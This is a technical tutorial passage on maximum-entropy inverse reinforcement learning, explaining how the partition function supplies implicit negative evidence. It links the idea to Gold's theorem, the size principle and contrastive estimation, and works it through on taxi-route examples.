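# The partition function as implicit negative evidence in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

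## Learning from good examples only

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. A reward function scores states, actions or whole courses of action. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to get the highest score it can, whereas IRL starts with a record of a person or system doing a task well and looks for scores that would explain the behaviour. This suits tasks that people find easy to do but hard to specify. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples, and point out that even pushing a peg into a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial reward function.

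Maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt IRL) is one of the standard families of such methods. It models the probability of a course of action as proportional to the exponential of its reward. Calculating the actual probability requires dividing by the partition function, which is the sum of exponentiated rewards over everything the demonstrator might have done. This sum makes up for a gap in the data, since demonstrations show only what to do. It also includes what the demonstrator could have done and didn't, so a reward function that rates those alternatives highly fits the demonstrations worse. The partition function therefore provides implicit negative evidence, which is evidence against a behaviour that comes from its absence among the examples, without a label marking it as bad.

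### A driver in a town

Suppose a taxi driver crosses a town from the station to the hospital. Each road segment is a state, and each turn at a junction is an action. A trajectory is the sequence of segments and turns in one whole trip. A policy gives the probability of each possible turn from each segment. The driver is the demonstrator, whose behaviour is recorded as an example to follow.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) did this with real taxi drivers in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments with 900,000 possible transitions between them, and collected GPS traces from 25 drivers over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns, and gave each count a weight. A route's reward is the weighted sum of its counts, so learning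 the reward means finding the 22 weights that explain the drivers' trips.

The difficulty arises even in a much smaller town with three routes from the station to the hospital: the ring road, the high street and the back lanes. Of ten recorded trips, seven use the ring road, two use the high street and one uses the back lanes.

### Why the trips do not settle the reward

Suppose that the driver never errs, so every recorded trip must earn the highest reward available. A reward of zero on every road meets this requirement, because all routes then tie and are therefore optimal, including detours that nobody has ever driven. Ziebart and colleagues mention this all-zero reward as a degenerate solution of the IRL problem. The ten trips above make the problem worse, because the driver used all three routes, and all ten trips can be optimal only if those routes tie. If the driver actually takes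 the second-best road sometimes, assuming that every trip is optimal prevents us from learning which of the three routes is better.

Even when a driver always takes the same turn at each junction, many different rewards fit the behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that any constant reward makes all actions optimal, and that one can also give the demonstrated action any positive reward and every other action zero. Some differences between the rewards that fit are harmless; doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which route is best. Gleave and Toyer note that other differences do matter, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. If the ring road closes, the learner (the policy in training) has to choose among roads with few or no recorded trips, and two rewards that fit every recorded trip can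 now favor different routes.

If we drop the requirement that the recorded trips be optimal and only maximize their reward, the total has no upper limit. Adding one point to every route raises the total for ten recorded trips by ten points, and this can be repeated indefinitely. With a reward built from road features, the quickest way to raise the score of the recorded trips is to put a large positive weight on every mile driven, which also raises the score of every other route.

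Comparing the demonstrated choice with the alternatives helps only partly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then looked for one that separates this policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. The all-zero reward scores badly because it creates no gap between policies. But the gap can still grow without limit, since doubling the rewards doubles it. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) on this method list the unbounded reward as a problem and cap the reward of any state by hand.

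### Gold's theorem

Researchers studying language learning had encountered the same difficulty decades earlier. A child hears sentences of a language but is rarely told which strings of words are not sentences. If the child guesses a grammar that allows too much, every sentence it hears will still fit that grammar.

E. Mark Gold published the central result in 1967. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) states it as follows. A language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. A text for a language is an infinite sequence that contains every string in the language at least once, in any order, and no other strings. A learner is a function that takes the strings seen so far and returns a guess at the language. The learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. It identifies a class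 of languages if it does this for every language in the class. Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify, from text, a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language.

The proof needs only a chain of languages L1, L2, L3 and so on, each strictly larger than the one before, and their union L∞. Any learner can be given sentences of L1 until its guess settles on L1, then sentences of L2 until it settles on L2, and so on up the chain. If the guess never settles on some Ln, the learner is given sentences of Ln forever and fails on a text for Ln. This case includes the learner that jumps early to L∞, since no later sentence of Ln can contradict that guess. If the guess settles at every stage, the whole sequence is a text for L∞, provided the sentences are chosen so that each one eventually appears. The guess changes infinitely often on this text, so the learner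 fails on L∞.

Gold also considered an "informant", which presents strings and labels each as inside or outside the language. From an informant, a learner can identify even the context-sensitive languages, a far richer class than the ones it cannot identify from text.

The proof does not depend on what a sentence is, as Johnson stresses against several critics of the theorem. If sentences are replaced by routes and the language by the set of acceptable routes, the theorem holds for any town where a driver may circle the block as often as he likes, because the number of routes is then infinite. Without such loops, the town has finitely many routes, and a learner can succeed by always guessing the smallest set that contains the trips so far. However, this learner generalises poorly, because until it has seen every acceptable route, its guess excludes all those that nobody has driven yet.

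The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children treat absence as evidence by predicting what they will hear and counting a failed prediction against the rule behind it. Johnson replies that the theorem covers all learners, including these. It also covers a learner that drops a hypothesis after 1,000 sentences without one of the sentences that would set it apart. By definition, a text can present its sentences in any order, so a sentence that belongs to the language may not appear in the first 1,000 places, or even the first million. Its absence is not evidence when nothing determines how often it should appear.

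For the same reason, Johnson doubts that the theorem has much to do with real children. Identification in the limit requires success on every text, while a child needs to succeed only in normal surroundings. This seems right, so the assumption to change is that the learner must succeed on every text.

### Examples with frequencies

Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, changed it. He assumed that the sentences are independent draws from a probability distribution, which belongs to the grammar being learned. He also gave each candidate grammar a prior probability, higher for grammars that are shorter to write down. The learner picks the grammar G for which the prior times the probability of the sample S is greatest:

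P(G | S) ∝ P(G) × P(S | G)

Two useless grammars fit any sample of good sentences: a universal grammar, which generates every string, and an ad hoc grammar, which generates only the sample. The prior counts against the ad hoc grammar, because a grammar that lists its sentences is long. The likelihood counts against the universal grammar.

Horning works this through on ten strings of the letters a and b, 32 letters in all. Every string in the sample has an even number of a's. A universal grammar for this alphabet has prior probability 2⁻¹⁵. A grammar that generates only the strings with an even number of a's is longer and has prior 2⁻²³, which makes it 256 times less probable before any data. But the universal grammar has four options at each step and gives each of them probability 1/4, while the narrower grammar has three and gives each 1/3. Over 32 letters, this makes the sample (4/3)³²,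 or nearly 10,000, times as probable under the narrower grammar. The narrower grammar therefore ends about 39 times as probable as the universal one (Horning, who rounds his logarithms, gets 44). The learner reaches this result without being told that strings with an odd number of a's are wrong, because such strings were likely under the universal grammar but did not appear.

Horning also proved that as the sample grows, the probability that the procedure guesses anything other than the best grammar approaches zero. The misleading sequences in Gold's proof can still occur, but their total probability is negligible. The prior can be nearly arbitrary as long as it gives the right grammar some probability. Horning acknowledges that the demanding assumption is that the draws are independent. He thought this was almost certainly true for pictures of particle tracks in bubble chambers, perhaps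 a good approximation for speech, and plainly false for some other uses.

Later work broadened the result. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* gives a method that learns, with probability one, any family of languages with computable membership tests, if the learner can compute a lower bound on how often each string occurs. Muggleton's *Learning from Positive Data* extends the Bayesian approach from grammars to logic programs, with arbitrarily low expected error. These results are compatible with Gold's because they make different assumptions about how examples are supplied and use a different standard of success.

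Cognitive scientists call the core of the argument the size principle, which is easiest to see with plain sets. Suppose a larger town has 100 routes between two points, 10 of which avoid a toll bridge, and three recorded trips all avoid it. If the driver picks at random among the 10 toll-free routes (the narrow hypothesis), those three trips have probability (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. If he picks at random among all 100 (the broad hypothesis), they have probability (1/100)³, or one in a million. The record is 1,000 times as likely under the narrow hypothesis, which is therefore now the more probable one unless the broad hypothesis was at least 1,000 times as probable to begin with. Each further toll-free trip multiplies the ratio by ten, even though no one has recorded a trip over the bridge and marked it as a mistake.

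The size principle applies only to examples drawn from the set in question, so it matters how the recorded trips were chosen. If a traffic officer had picked three routes for her own reasons and then checked that the driver would accept them, both hypotheses would predict the same answers and the ratio would be one.

### Graded preferences and the partition function

A set is all or nothing, and drivers are not like that. The one in the small town prefers the ring road and still takes the lanes now and then. The Boltzmann distribution, a form that comes from statistical physics, carries the same reasoning over to preferences that come in degrees. Write τ for a trajectory and r(τ) for its reward. Then the model's probability for τ is

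p_r(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(r), where Z(r) = Σ exp(r(τ′)), summed over all possible trajectories τ′.

Z(r) is the partition function. Routes with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra point of reward multiplies a route's probability, relative to the others, by e, about 2.7. Ziebart and colleagues derived this form from the principle of maximum entropy. Of the many distributions over routes that match the average feature counts of the recorded trips, they chose the one closest to uniform, which is exponential in the reward.

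The size principle is a special case. If every route in a set has reward zero and every route outside it has reward minus infinity, the exponentials are one and zero respectively. Z is then the number of routes in the set, and each of those routes has probability 1/Z.

In the small town, rewards of 1.95 for the ring road, 0.69 for the high street and 0 for the lanes have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1. So Z is 10, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which match the frequencies in the record. The all-zero reward has Z equal to 3 and gives each route a probability of one third. This makes the ten trips about 19 times less likely, so the all-zero reward is no longer a perfect fit. Adding a point to every route's reward doesn't help either, because Z grows by the same factor as the exponentials and the probabilities don't change. In logarithms, log p_r(τ) = r(τ) − log Z(r). Raising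 the reward of a demonstrated route increases the first term, but raising the reward of any route, demonstrated or not, also increases log Z(r), which is subtracted.

Even with normalisation, good examples don't fully determine the reward. If all ten trips had used the ring road, and the reward could take any value on each route, the fit would keep improving as the ring road's reward rose above the others, and the gap would again grow without limit. Normalising caps the probability at one but does not cap the reward. Cao and colleagues show that even perfect knowledge of a policy of this random, reward-weighted kind leaves one free number per state, because a high reward now and the prospect of a high reward later can produce the same choice. On a map like Pittsburgh's, with about 300,000 segments and three turns from each, 300,000 of the 900,000 numbers would be free. Limiting the reward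 to 22 weights leaves far less ambiguity.

The choice to sum Z over whole routes also matters. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model with one that normalises separately at each junction. If three paths are equally good and two share their first turn, the junction-by-junction model gives the path that doesn't a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the whole-route model gives each path a third. On taxi trips held back from training, the whole-route model reached an average log probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the junction-by-junction model. The formula is exact when a turn always leads to the same road. When the outcome of an action is partly random, Gleave and Toyer recommend a variant, maximum causal entropy, because the plain version favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

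The number of routes grows exponentially with their length. A recursion over a known map can still compute the partition function, but most problems have no such map, so practitioners sample alternatives to the demonstrations from the learner itself. There are four ways to understand these samples. They can be alternatives in a likelihood, which compete with the demonstrations for probability. They can be noise with a known label, which a classifier learns to distinguish from the demonstrations. They can be one side of a game that ends when the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrator's. Or they can be unlabelled data, some of which may be as good as the demonstrations.

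## The likelihood view: every alternative competes with the demonstrations

The probabilities of all possible routes add up to one, so a route can gain probability only if others lose it. On the likelihood view, the alternatives to a demonstration are the routes that would lose probability if the demonstration gained it. They need no labels and don't have to be bad. The case for this view rests on a short derivation that starts with averages and later arrives at a likelihood.

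### From matching averages to an exponential model

Ziebart and colleagues built on a result that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. Suppose a route's reward is a weighted sum w·f(τ), where f(τ) lists the route's features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and w lists their weights. The average reward of a set of trips is then w times the average features of those trips. If the learner's trips have the same average features as the demonstrator's, they earn the same average reward whatever the true weights are, so the learner can drive as well as the demonstrator without knowing those weights.

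Many distributions over routes share the same averages, however. If two routes have identical features, any split of the trips between them gives the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some routes on grounds that the features do not supply. Gleave and Toyer also mention a game-theoretic justification. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those with the right averages, predicting with the highest-entropy one minimises the worst-case expected log loss (the average of minus the log probability of what happens).

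The problem is now to maximise the entropy subject to two constraints,

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1,

where f̄ stands for the average features of the demonstrations. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, w to the averages and μ to the total, and sets the derivative with respect to every P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + μ = 0, so P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) × exp(μ − 1).

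The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every route, and it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to add up to one. The result is the Boltzmann distribution p_r with reward r(τ) = w·f(τ). The maximisation itself contains no reward. The weights w enter it as multipliers that enforce the match, and they can be read as the weights of a reward function only once the solution is derived.

Ziebart and colleagues point out that the weights that satisfy the constraint on averages also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations under p_r, so the weights can be found by maximising that likelihood. A current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), also derives the likelihood objective from entropy, but uses an integral instead of a sum because robots move continuously.

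### The gradient

For N demonstrations τ₁ to τ_N, the average log-likelihood is

L(r) = (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ) − log Z(r).

Recent work such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still maximises this expression, up to the factor 1/N. To find the direction in which to change the weights, we need the derivative of log Z:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) Σ exp(r(τ)) f(τ) = Σ p_r(τ) f(τ).

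Each exponential divided by Z is the model's own probability for that route, so the derivative is the average of the features under the model. The whole gradient is therefore

∇L = f̄ − Σ p_r(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrations' average minus the model's own average. The demonstrations' average raises the reward of whatever the record contains. The model's average is the implicit negative evidence. If every route has a separate reward of its own, the gradient for route τ is just p(τ) − p_r(τ), its share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the model.

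The strength of this negative evidence against a route depends on the probability the model currently gives it. A route with a probability of 30% gets a strong downward push, while a detour with a probability of one in a billion gets almost none. The push on a route stops once its probability under the model matches its probability in the record. With enough demonstrations and a flexible enough reward, maximum likelihood therefore makes p_r equal to p.

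When the reward is a weighted sum of features, L is concave in the weights, so a gradient method cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. If the reward is a neural network, this is no longer guaranteed. Gleave and Toyer add that the entropy argument no longer applies either, because it relied on matching fixed features. They note that the likelihood and its gradient still keep their form, with the gradient of the reward in place of f, and that the method still seems to work well in practice.

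Economists reached almost the same model by another route. Dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, assumes that people maximise reward over time and that a random shock, which the researcher cannot see, shifts the appeal of each option. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the shocks have a particular extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities take the exponential form. Under this second interpretation, the demonstrator makes no mistakes, and the choices appear random because the observer cannot see the shocks.

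### Three routes

Suppose routes A, B and C all start with a reward of zero, and each reward can move independently. Of ten demonstrations, eight take A, two take B and none takes C. One gradient step of size 1 does the following:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model's probability before the step | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | +0.47 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
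| Reward after the step | 0.47 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| Model's probability after the step | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

C loses reward although nobody labelled it bad. B also loses reward, although two of the ten drivers chose it, because the model predicted it for a third of the trips and it was chosen for only a fifth. Labelling B's two trips "good" would not have prevented this, since maximizing the likelihood matches predicted frequencies to observed ones.

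B's reward falls for the first four steps, until B's probability is about 0.19, and rises from the fifth step on. Training eventually makes A four times as probable as B, which requires A's reward to be log 4, or about 1.39 points, higher than B's.

C's reward never settles. Its gradient is minus C's probability, which is never zero, so the reward keeps falling, though more and more slowly. After a hundred steps, C's probability is below 1%. The likelihood has no maximum at any finite reward for C. C's absence from ten trips may not be enough evidence for such a low reward, but the likelihood alone has no term that limits the fall.

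One of two common remedies is regularisation, which penalises large rewards. If we subtract 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards from L, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.06, −0.12 and −0.94, and C still has a probability of about 9%. Ten trips give only a rough estimate of the average features, so we can ask the model to match them within a margin of error. Ziebart and colleagues cite a related result by Dudík and Schapire, that allowing this margin amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights. The algorithm in Ziebart and colleagues' taxi study has a similar effect.

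The other remedy is to tie C to the other routes through shared features. Suppose the reward is a single weight times the distance on narrow lanes, and that A has no lanes, B has one kilometre and C has two. The demonstrations average 0.2 km of lane per trip. The model matches this average when the weight is about −1.72 per kilometre, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03. C's reward settles at −3.45, because lowering it further would require a heavier penalty on lanes, which would make B too rare to fit the two recorded trips.

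Without Z, the gradient of the lane weight would be the demonstrations' average, +0.2, at every step. The weight would grow without limit, as described in the previous section, and C, the route with the most lane, would end up with the highest reward. The failure is milder if each route has its own reward. A then gains 0.8 per step, B gains 0.2 and C stays at zero. The order is right, but the gap between A and B grows without limit, so the model would soon give B a probability near zero.

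### Computing the sum exactly

The gradient requires the model's average over all routes, and even a small map has too many to list. Twenty junctions in a row, each offering two roads that rejoin before the next junction, give more than a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues compute the average without listing the routes, by making two passes over the map. Their technique is similar to one that statisticians use to label sequences.

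The backward pass starts at the destination. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of getting from place s to the destination. At the destination itself this is 1. Everywhere else,

Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′), summed over the available actions a,

where s′ is the place to which action a leads. The value of Z(s) at the start of the trip is the partition function. The probability of each turn is its term in the sum divided by Z(s).

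In the small town from the previous section, the exponentiated rewards of the ring road, the high street and the back lanes were 7, 2 and 1. Suppose the high street and the lanes both begin at the market square, and the ring road leaves directly from the station. The backward pass gives the square a value of 2 + 1 = 3 and the station a value of 7 + 3 = 10. At the station, the driver takes the ring road with probability 7/10 and heads for the square with probability 3/10. At the square, he picks the high street with probability 2/3. The three routes therefore have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in proportion to their exponentiated rewards.

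The forward pass turns these choices into expected visits. It starts with one unit of probability at the station and splits it according to the turn probabilities, sending 0.7 to the ring road and 0.3 to the square. The 0.3 then splits into 0.2 and 0.1 on the roads leaving the square. To get the model's average features, we multiply each road's features by its expected visits and add up the results. The work grows with the number of turns on the map, and for the twenty junctions the backward pass adds up 40 terms.

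With V(s) = log Z(s), the backward pass becomes V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + V(s′)). Gleave and Toyer compare this with the ordinary best-route calculation, which takes the maximum over actions instead of a "soft" maximum. Computing log Z is thus a planning problem, and every reward update requires solving it again.

Loops can make the partition function Z infinite. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks as often as he likes, and each lap has a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with weight exp(−0.5n), so together they add (2 × exp(−0.5))ⁿ, or about 1.21ⁿ, to Z. This amount grows with n, so the sum diverges. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every reward is negative. They also note that Z is finite at the best-fitting weights as long as the recorded trips end, but an optimiser can still try weights that make Z infinite before it reaches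 them.

### When outcomes are random

The formula needs more care when an action can have several outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues' original extension multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of the outcomes along it. In an example from Gleave and Toyer, a long road always leads to the goal, while a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in disaster. The goal has reward 1 and the disaster −100. Without discounting, the long road has weight e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the disaster almost zero. After normalisation, the long road has probability 2/3 and the successful shortcut 1/3.

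No driver could behave like this, because anyone who takes the shortcut often enough to be lucky a third of the time will also be unlucky a third of the time. The model scores paths as if a driver could choose to be lucky at a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69 points. In the backward pass, the error is in the value of the shortcut, which is calculated as the log of the average of exp(V) over its outcomes. This gives 0.31, close to the value of the good outcome.

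Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and two co-authors introduced in 2010, takes the plain average of V over the outcomes instead. That gives the shortcut a value of −49.5, so the model assigns it almost no probability. The method maximises causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the choice of actions. As Rawat and Rust explain, ordinary entropy also includes the randomness of the environment, so an uncertain outcome counts as a bonus. With causal entropy, the log-likelihood becomes the average reward of the demonstrations minus V at the start, up to a constant, and its gradient is still the demonstrations' average minus the model's. The correction changes which alternatives are likely under the model, but they still provide negative evidence.

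*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) defends the original model by deriving it rigorously as the distribution that stays closest to the environment's dynamics while matching the demonstrations' averages. This derivation justifies the formula as an estimate of what happened, but it doesn't make the lucky shortcut any more achievable.

They also found, more importantly for anyone who runs the code, that the published backward and forward passes compute the model's average only approximately. Ziebart confirmed this to them, and most public implementations copied the approximation. They replaced it with an exact algorithm and compared the two on a slippery 4-by-4 grid with 50 demonstrations. Optimising the reward learned with the exact algorithm lost 55 in value under the true reward, compared with 634 and 597 for the passes published in 2008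 and 2010. On taxi trips from Porto, with 13,551 routes for training and 5,808 for testing, the exact version predicted routes best. The 2008 algorithm's error in the second term of the gradient, and therefore in the negative evidence, was large enough that it did worse than always choosing the shortest path.

### Label bias

Models that normalise separately at each junction score a turn by the best route that follows it. In the previous section's example of three equally good routes, they give the ring-road route a probability of a half instead of a third. With all rewards at zero, the backward pass of the maximum-entropy model gives the market square a value of 2, because two routes lead on from it, and the ring road a value of 1, so a driver heads for the square two times out of three. The per-junction models split the trips evenly, because the best route in either direction has reward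 zero.

When routes compete only with others that branch off at the same junction, those in parts of the map with many branches get too little probability. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences. They point out that the best route may then not be the most probable, and that the probabilities can change for the return journey.

Label bias also produces false negative evidence, because the layout of the streets can lower a route's learned reward even when drivers don't dislike that route. Suppose drivers are indifferent and take each of the three routes a third of the time. The per-junction model initially gives the ring road a probability of 1/2, so the gradient for the ring road's reward is 1/3 − 1/2, and the reward falls. Training converges only when routes through the square are worth log 2, or about 0.69 points, more than the ring road.

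Normalising step by step is harmless if the score of each step includes everything that can follow. The backward pass, for example, produces one set of probabilities per junction. Language models that predict one token at a time are another example. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes them as using a network to learn directly the quantity that would otherwise require a sum over all continuations. By the chain rule of probability, their step-by-step training is exact maximum likelihood for the whole sequence. However, such a model no longer has the single global score for a sequence that IRL is meant to recover.

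### Taxis in Pittsburgh and trips on Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested these differences on their taxi data. They split the 25 drivers' GPS traces, which covered more than 100,000 miles, into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and end points.

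| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Per-junction model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Per-junction model, highest-reward route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning finds a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative by a margin, but it gives no probabilities. MaxEnt IRL scored best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It led the per-junction model by only about one percentage point of distance. Its lead in log probability was more substantial, making the drivers' actual routes nearly three times as probable on (geometric) average. This would be expected if label bias distorts the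 probabilities more than the choice of the best route.

To save time and avoid loops, Ziebart and colleagues normalised the model in this study over a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than all routes. A route outside the class doesn't appear in Z, so nothing pushes its reward down directly. With only 22 weights this is probably safe, because the excluded routes share their features with the included ones. The restriction also means that the 2008 algorithm's poor performance in Porto, where Snoswell and colleagues ran it over the whole map, need not contradict the good result in Pittsburgh.

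*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the approach to a road network with 200 million states, using 110 million training trips. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application. The Google Maps paper describes the task as classification with infinitely many classes, where each valid route from origin to destination is a class and the demonstrated route is the correct one. Worldwide, routes chosen using the learned rewards exactly matched the driver's route on 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for routes chosen using travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

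In one case from Nottingham, the gradient increased a road's reward. The map data marked the road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the initial rewards favored a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road far more often than the model predicted, and training corrected the error by giving that segment a large positive reward.

The Google team also compared the two kinds of normalisation across nine metropolitan areas and found almost no difference. With the richest reward model, whole-route normalisation found the exact route on 50.1% of car trips and the per-junction model on 49.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the per-junction model was slightly ahead, at 55.5% against 54.9%. This measure covers only the highest-reward route, so it would not detect distorted probabilities, but the result suggests that label bias matters little for recommending routes when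 data are plentiful. The most accurate method was a hybrid that counts all routes for the first few steps and only the best one after that. The team guesses that people plan this way too. Whole-route training was also less stable, with spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero and the backward pass stopped converging.

### Where the probability comes from

Using a class of reasonably good paths raises the question of which alternatives belong in the sum. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, asked it about language, and it is they who describe the alternatives as "implicit negative evidence". Training, they write, pushes probability towards the observed examples, so one should also ask "from where" it comes. Their answer is to choose the source deliberately. For each observed sentence x they define a neighbourhood N(x), which contains x and a number of altered versions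 of it, and maximise the probability of x given that the sentence is one of these:

exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x′)), summed over x′ in N(x).

This objective has the same form as the one in MaxEnt IRL, but its denominator sums over fewer alternatives. The report calls the set of alternatives in the sum the contrast set. The partition function is the special case in which the contrast set contains every possible alternative. Smith and Eisner stress that the neighbours are not hard negatives. The objective moves probability away from them but does not require them to be ungrammatical, and some are grammatical.

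Their example is the sentence "Natural language is a delicate thing". Deleting one of its six words at random makes it ungrammatical two times out of three, and swapping two adjacent words always does. The altered sentences keep roughly the same meaning, yet the writer chose the original, presumably because it was the most grammatical option. A model that explains this choice has to capture something about syntax.

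To test the idea, Smith and Eisner trained models to label words with their parts of speech, using unlabelled newspaper text and a dictionary of each word's possible tags. The standard method for such problems, expectation-maximisation (EM), treats the tags as unknown and makes the observed sentences as probable as possible among all sentences. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous words that each method tagged correctly, for two amounts of training text.

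| Contrast set | 12,000 words | 96,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences of the same length | 74.9 | 78.9 |
| One deletion or one swap | 70.8 | 75.2 |
| Swap two adjacent words | 72.7 | 74.7 |
| All sentences (EM) | 49.5 | 60.9 |
| Delete one word | 55.4 | 59.9 |
| Delete any run of words | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| Random choice among the allowed tags | 35.2 | 35.1 |

Swapping neighbouring words beat EM by about 23 points with 12,000 words of text and by nearly 14 with 96,000. Deleting words helped a little on the small sample but fell behind EM on the large one, because deletion often leaves good English. For example, "a delicate thing" becomes "a thing", and a model learns little about parts of speech from having to prefer one over the other. The number of alternatives doesn't explain the ranking, since deleting any run of words gives a much larger contrast set than swapping neighbours and does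 far worse.

The contrast set of same-length sentences comes closest to the full partition function, and it did best with a complete dictionary. Smith and Eisner then removed the rarer words from the dictionary, which let those words take any tag. In a test on 24,000 words with a coarser set of tags, accuracy over all words fell from 87.8% to 62.8% for the same-length set, below EM's 66.5%, but only from 90.4% to 71.7% for swaps. When the models could also use spelling, such as word endings, the swap model recovered to 89.5% at its best setting and the same-length model to only 73.6%.

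Most random strings of the same length contain different words from the observed sentence, so a model can favor the observed sentence by learning which words are common, without learning how words fit together. Smith and Eisner found that the same-length model had in fact learned the more accurate word frequencies. Swapped sentences contain exactly the same words as the original, so a model can only tell them apart by word order. This explanation applies well beyond grammar. An alternative is informative when it resembles the demonstration in every respect except the one the model should learn.

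Taxi trips already have some of this built in, because each one competes only with routes between the same two points. Favouring popular destinations therefore doesn't improve the reward's fit, so the reward has to explain the choice of roads. Smith and Eisner also describe the other training examples as a poor contrast set, because each example then gains probability at the expense of others that are also good.

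A small contrast set can leave some differences in reward undetermined. If neighbourhoods don't overlap, adding the same amount to the reward of a sentence and all its neighbours doesn't change the objective, so training doesn't determine how rewards in one neighbourhood compare with those in another. With the full partition function, every alternative competes with every other, so all differences in reward affect the objective. The full sum is safer when the reward has the right form and the data are ample, but a well-chosen neighbourhood can do better when the model could fit the data in an easy, unhelpful way.

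## Estimating the partition function from the learner's own behaviour

The backward pass computes Z exactly, but it has to visit every state and needs to know where every action leads. This is possible on a road map but not for a robot arm. With seven joints, dividing each joint's angle and speed into just ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states, and nobody can predict exactly how a plate will slide along the wires of a rack. The backward pass also saves work on a map because many routes share a junction. In text, the state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state, and the backward pass would have to treat every possible continuation separately.

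### Replacing the sum with samples

Let q(τ) be the probability that some sampler, such as a policy, produces trajectory τ. Multiplying and dividing each term of the partition function by q(τ) changes nothing:

Z = Σ exp(r(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × [exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)].

The right-hand side is an average over the sampler's trajectories. We can therefore estimate Z by drawing some trajectories τⱼ and averaging their weights, wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ). This is importance sampling. Dividing by q makes up for the sampler's habits, because a route that the sampler rarely takes counts for more when it does turn up. The same weights give an estimate of the model's average features, so the gradient becomes

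∇L ≈ f̄ − Σ wⱼ f(τⱼ) / Σ wⱼ.

With routes A, B and C again and all rewards at zero, Z is 3. Eight of the ten demonstrations use A, two use B and none uses C. If the sampler takes the routes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability that ten samples all miss C is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The table shows the results for a sample of seven A and three B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
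| Weight of one sample | 1.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Samples drawn | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of the total weight | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Estimated gradient | +0.26 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Exact gradient | +0.47 | −0.13 | −0.33 |

The estimate of Z is 2.17 instead of 3. C gets no negative evidence, and B gets twice what it should. After one step of size 1, C has a higher reward than B, although two drivers chose B and nobody chose C. The estimate of Z is right on average, but only because other draws give estimates that are too high. A draw of five A, three B and two C, for example, gives 3.83 and puts more than half of the negative evidence on C.

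Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, show that the number of samples such an estimate needs in general depends on how much of the model's probability lies on trajectories that the model produces far more often than the sampler does. If the model and sampler have no trajectories in common, no finite number of samples is enough. Otherwise, the number that suffices grows exponentially with the KL divergence between them, which is the average of log(p_r(τ)/q(τ)) over the model's trajectories.

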